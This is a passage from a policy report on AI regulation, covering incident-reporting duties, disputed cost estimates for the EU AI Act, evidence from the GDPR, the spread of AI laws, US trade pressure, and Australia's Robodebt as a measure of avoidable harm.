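If *C* is $10 million and outsiders would find one hidden breach in 20, the fine has to exceed $190 million. California's maximum is $1 million. If evaluators inside the company raise the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine of just over $10 million is enough. Protecting companies that report promptly would also help, by lowering *C*. The review recommended exploring such protections, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not mention limits on how officials may use what a company discloses.

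Someone also has to receive the warning, and states that join the nuclear notification convention must name a contact point that is available at all hours. With an equivalent list for AI, OpenAI would not have had to choose an inbox, and Services Australia would not have found the message a day and a half later. Many governments, including most of the 24 that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, would first have to set up an office to run the contact point. A shared severity scale, like the nuclear one, would help officials decide whom to alert, but the country whose system the agent entered should have a say in the rating because the developer has an interest in a low one.

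The nuclear convention can rely on governments to give the warning, because a government will usually know about an accident at its own power station. But American officials may not know about an agent in an American laboratory, so the developer would have to warn the affected country directly and copy in the developer's own government. The duty has to be in the developer's home law to bind developers that do no business in the affected country. For most frontier models that means American law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty. Australia's review was also meant to inform work on common international standards for incident reports. Australia and the United States both belong to the network of safety institutes, which could draft the form and the contact list without waiting for Congress, though only legislators can make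 companies use them.

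## What a country loses and gains by acting first

Australia plans to legislate in 2027, when it can borrow from the EU, South Korea and California, which had little to copy themselves. Whether those three were right to act early depends on what it cost their companies, whether other countries followed, how hard the United States pushed back and what countries lose by waiting. Researchers have measured very little of this for AI, because the EU's duties for high-risk AI have not started and South Korea is not yet fining anyone. The best measurements are of the EU's older data protection law.

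### The €31 billion estimate

The most quoted estimate of the AI Act's cost dates from July 2021, when the Act was still a three-month-old Commission proposal. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller drew on a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies had written for the Commission. CEPS's reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), argued that he had misused the study's numbers.

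CEPS had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if its maker did not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS suspects that Mueller applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. If so, he assumed total investment of about €182 billion.

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Extra cost on that share | Cost over five years |
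|---|---|---|
| 100%, Mueller's apparent assumption | 17% | €31 billion |
| 35%, the share of the economy in sectors he counted as high-risk | 17% | €11 billion |
| 10%, the assumption in CEPS's study | 17% | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | 4.5%, the middle of the Commission's range | €0.8 billion |

The 35% figure is too high because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that grades or admits students, but not the whole school system.

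The European Commission's own estimate, in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), was lower still, at a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. This estimate also deserves some suspicion, because the Commission's internal review board gave a draft of the assessment a negative opinion.

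Much of the gap comes from one item, the quality management system. CEPS put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small firm is probably the sum of €330,000 and €71,400. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defended counting this cost, while Commission staff called it "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have such a system. The staff are right about companies like medical device makers, which have had quality systems for years, but Mueller is right about the start-up that sells the hiring program, which probably has none. TechRound's *Experts Comment* makes the same point about a three-person firm with a CV-screening tool, which has the same duties as a company with 10,000 employees.

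The disputed figures are still repeated despite the rebuttal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the cost as up to €400,000 and 17%, and the €31 billion figure appeared in a March 2026 headline, though the article gives no source for it.

### Newer estimates

In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a firm with 50 workers and one high-risk product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, which could take 40% of its profits. The upper figure seems to mix one-off and recurring costs. She cites a German study that gives €300,000 for annual operation, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so half of the "initial" cost recurs every year. The study is apparently based on the interviews with 23 AI providers described in *Making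 digital regulation work*.

Her most useful evidence is a single case. Animals kept setting off the safety barriers in a factory at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people. It then looked at the Act's requirements and abandoned the project. An industry lobby chose the example, and nobody can check it. But it shows a kind of loss that none of the estimates include, where a company decides not to build a product.

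By November 2025 the European Commission had conceded that there were no reliable calculations of compliance costs, because most of the AI Act did not yet apply. Its staff repeated the 2021 estimate of about €10,000 as a theoretical maximum for a company that follows standard business procedures. They also surveyed companies that had promised to comply early. A fifth of those who answered one question expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without harmonised standards, and 27% expected a rise of 20–50%. Only 44 companies took part, and the exact percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 answers to that question, so the fifth may be three firms. The Commission was also using the survey to justify postponing the high-risk duties. It is still plausible that a lack of standards raises costs, since some providers must pay an outside assessor when there is no standard to follow.

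The Commission's estimates are also hard to reconcile. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission expected its changes to the Act to save up to €429.5 million a year, close to the top of its earlier estimate of what the whole Act would cost by 2025. Just over half of the saving (€222.75 million) comes from relaxing the duty to train staff in AI, a duty legislators added after the 2021 assessment. The new timetable accounts for €68 million to €204 million. Either the original estimate was too low or the savings are too high, and the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have shown which.

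The cost of complying with strict AI rules looks small for the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of internal tests, outside tests and documentation under the strictest draft rules then being negotiated. It assumed five extra staff for at least three months on San Francisco salaries. The estimate was about €0.8 million for a model that needed an investment of €61 million (1.34%), and €1.4 million for one that needed €2 billion (0.07%). Because compliance costs rise much more slowly than investment, they are a heavier burden for smaller developers. The Future Society favoured strict rules, and its estimate excludes delays and the cost of fixing a model that fails its tests.

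Delay may matter more to a large company than paperwork. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Only Meta knows how much the Act contributed to that decision. TechRound cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of European developers blamed regulation for late launches, but the sample included Britain, which has no AI Act, so the survey is weak evidence of the Act's own effect.

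### What the data-protection law did

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. It came before most comparable laws elsewhere, and economists have had years to study its effects.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. It found 17.6% fewer deals per week in the EU and 39.6% less money in the average deal. The comparison with the United States accounts for worldwide swings in investment, but the study covers only the first months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

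In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. They used a model of the app market to estimate that the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. They observed the fall in new apps directly, but the long-run losses depend on the model. The law covers any developer with European users, so few unaffected apps were left for comparison.

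The EU's data protection law appears to have deterred good apps as well as weak ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of a paper NBER published, reports that entry of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. If the law had deterred only weak apps, the number of successful ones would have barely fallen. Developers apparently cannot tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so when a law nearly halves entry, successes fall by almost as much. The summary also reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law, but the estimate of consumers' losses does not include this benefit.

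*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. It found that firms in the EU cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, compared with similar American firms. Firms behaved as if the law had made data 20% more expensive. This is the firmest of the three results because it is based on records of actual use by existing companies.

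The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI. The GDPR reached nearly every company with customers, whereas the Commission expects 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk under the AI Act. If a tenth of AI products were high-risk and the Act halved their entry, as the GDPR did for apps, total entry would fall by about 5%. However, Europe would have about half as many new programs for hiring, credit and medical diagnosis. Buyers in these fields are also more cautious than people who download a free app. A hospital may prefer a certified product, so a law could increase demand for some products, though no study has yet measured this.

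Fixed compliance costs discourage small firms more than large ones, and uncertainty in a law's first years makes investors wait. Both effects apply with more force to the AI Act because, unlike the GDPR, it depends on dozens of unfinished technical standards.

### Whether other countries follow

A country that regulates early may make up for some of its losses if its law becomes the global standard. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the global spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. In her account, a company that sells worldwide will follow EU rules everywhere if the European market is too large to leave, the rules are stricter than others, and making separate versions of the product costs too much. Other governments may later copy the law, partly because their own exporters already comply with it. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected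 parts of the EU's AI Act to spread in both ways. They thought large American companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to follow it outside the EU.

Whether a company follows a rule abroad depends on whether doing so costs less than maintaining a separate version of its product. Suppose the seller of the hiring program would pay €200,000 a year to maintain a second version for customers outside the EU. It has already cleaned its training data to meet EU rules, and using the same data elsewhere costs nothing, so every customer gets the better data. But suppose an EU rule effectively requires a human check that costs €1 per applicant, and the program handles a million applicants a year outside the EU. Extending the check to them would cost €1 million a year, so the seller will switch off the check outside the EU.

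The few known cases suggest that safety frameworks carry over between regions more easily than incident reports. Most large American developers signed the EU's code of practice, and a safety framework written for the EU also helps them in California. Reports are easy to limit to one region. OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the European Commission, yet Australia waited 84 days for an email about Medicare. A company can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did, instead of applying European rules worldwide.

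Several governments passed AI laws in 2025 that invite comparison with the EU's or South Korea's.

| Law | Passed or signed | Resemblance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI promotion law | May 2025 | South Korea's emphasis on promotion | No fines |
| Kazakhstan's AI law | November 2025 | The EU's classes of risk and bans on practices such as social scoring | No comparable system of harmonised standards |
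| Vietnam's AI law | December 2025 | The EU's classes of risk; South Korea's mix of duties and promotion | In force within three months |
| Taiwan's basic law on AI | December 2025 | South Korea's basic-law format | Leaves risk classes to later work; no fines |
| California's and New York's frontier laws | September and December 2025 | South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Duties only for frontier developers |

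Similarity between AI laws is weak evidence that one government copied another. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so California and South Korea more probably share an American source. The strongest cases of EU influence are Kazakhstan and Vietnam, but both have also joined China's new AI organisation, so a government can evidently adopt the EU's categories without aligning with it politically.

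South Korea hopes to shape global rules but has had little success so far, though its Act has been in force for less than a year. The law professor in Seoul who was sceptical before it took effect told Jie that credibility "takes more than going first". Singapore, for example, has no general AI law, yet it helped lead all three of the international joint tests because it had people who could run them.

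### Pressure from Washington

Early laws also attract complaints from the country whose companies they affect most. The table's entries up to March 2025 come from *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), and the later ones are the governments' public statements.

| Date | American step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump tells the World Economic Forum that EU fines on Apple, Google and Meta are "a form of taxation" |
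| February 2025 | He orders officials to prepare tariffs and other measures against foreign digital taxes and rules that discriminate against US companies |
| March 2025 | The US trade representative's annual report on trade barriers expands its coverage of digital rules |
| August 2025 | In a joint statement, the EU agrees to address "unjustified digital trade barriers"; days later Trump threatens countries that have digital taxes or rules with tariffs and limits on chip exports |
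| November 2025 | In a joint fact sheet, South Korea promises not to discriminate against US companies in its digital rules |
| December 2025 | The trade representative names European companies that could face restrictions in return for EU digital rules |

Few of these steps concern AI law itself. Kraus also reports that the administration lobbied against carrying out the AI Act, and that the American AI safety institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must now guard against foreign rules that burden American technology. The center belongs to the network of institutes trying to agree on test methods, so one member has instructions to resist some of the rules those methods might support.

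In this period, the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive and then delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Kraus points out that some of the resistance came from within Europe and began before Trump's second term. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded Mistral AI, warned that the Act could kill the company. France had also begun to question the liability directive before Trump won the election.

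American pressure was probably not the main reason the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, started on time, as did the power to fine. The delay helps every provider of a high-risk system, including many European ones.

South Korea changed less. Its parliament had passed the Act before Trump returned to office. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025) called the law both an opportunity and a potential challenge for American companies, and encouraged them to send comments to the Korean ministry. It noted that the science minister had reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation in April 2025, months before the joint fact sheet. The fact sheet mentions platform rules and network fees but does not name the AI law. Seoul kept the requirement to appoint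 a local representative, which applies only to foreign companies. The year without fines helps both foreign companies and Korean start-ups. The American threats are on record, but no document shows that they changed either country's AI law.

### Countries that wait

A country that waits avoids the cost of writing early rules that may soon need correcting. It can copy EN 18286, use Singapore's free testing tools and study 461 questions about points that caused confusion in Korea before choosing its own definitions. Its companies have no compliance costs at home, though those that export to the EU will still have to pay to comply there.

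Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated 35 speeches and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the Union, for their emphasis on development and on safety. All 14 strategies scored high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, and those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored low. When governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. They gave little attention to dependence on foreign technology or to the dangers of more capable models.

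The ratings are two readers' judgements of official texts and reflect what governments emphasise, which may differ from what they do. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low. The sample also over-represents active governments, because most African states have no AI strategy.

Foreign AI products reach a country even if it postpones its own rules. Iluobe and Selvan argue that the harm has already arrived, in response to the view that safety is a luxury for a government short of hospitals and electricity. Altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election.

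They also fear that the choices others make now will be hard to reverse. Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models. Safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, according to research they cite.

Passing a law early would not by itself give these countries more say over standards. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes without having a general AI law, but other members ran the models in the joint tests, probably because they had the computers and staff. A government with a small budget would probably gain more influence by paying three engineers to attend standards meetings than by copying the EU's AI Act, and it could still legislate later. Nobody has measured how much influence a country loses by joining late, and so far the claim that it loses any is based only on which countries attended the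 meetings.

### Acting first compared with deploying first

A government can also be early in use and late in law, and the costs of that choice fall on different people.

| | Legislating first | Deploying first without rules | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compliance costs and abandoned products | Lawsuits and repairs afterwards | Estimates for AI; measurements for data protection |
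| People affected | Less harm, if the rules work | Harm that may stay hidden for years | Some scandals counted; no measure of what AI laws prevent |
| Influence abroad | Others may copy the law | Others may copy the practice | Similar laws exist; their cause is inferred |
| Foreign pressure | Threats over digital rules | Little reason for any | Threats documented; their effect inferred |

Australia's Robodebt system provides one of the few figures for the harm a country might avoid by regulating AI early. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to compare welfare recipients' reported earnings with an average of their annual income and send them demands for money. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The system did simple arithmetic, so it is an imperfect guide to AI.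 Existing law already forbade what it did, and a new statute might not have stopped it. But testing its error rate on a few hundred cases, as rules for high-risk AI would normally require, should have exposed the fault.

The amount collected was roughly €470 million, close to the most that the Commission once expected the AI Act to cost all European companies by 2025. On Bonefeld-Dahl's estimate of €3.3 billion a year, the Act would have to prevent seven such failures annually to pay for itself, which is a lot even for 27 countries. If her figure is ten times too high, preventing one every 17 months would be enough. The argument therefore depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and neither the Commission nor industry will have actual costs to check them against before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.
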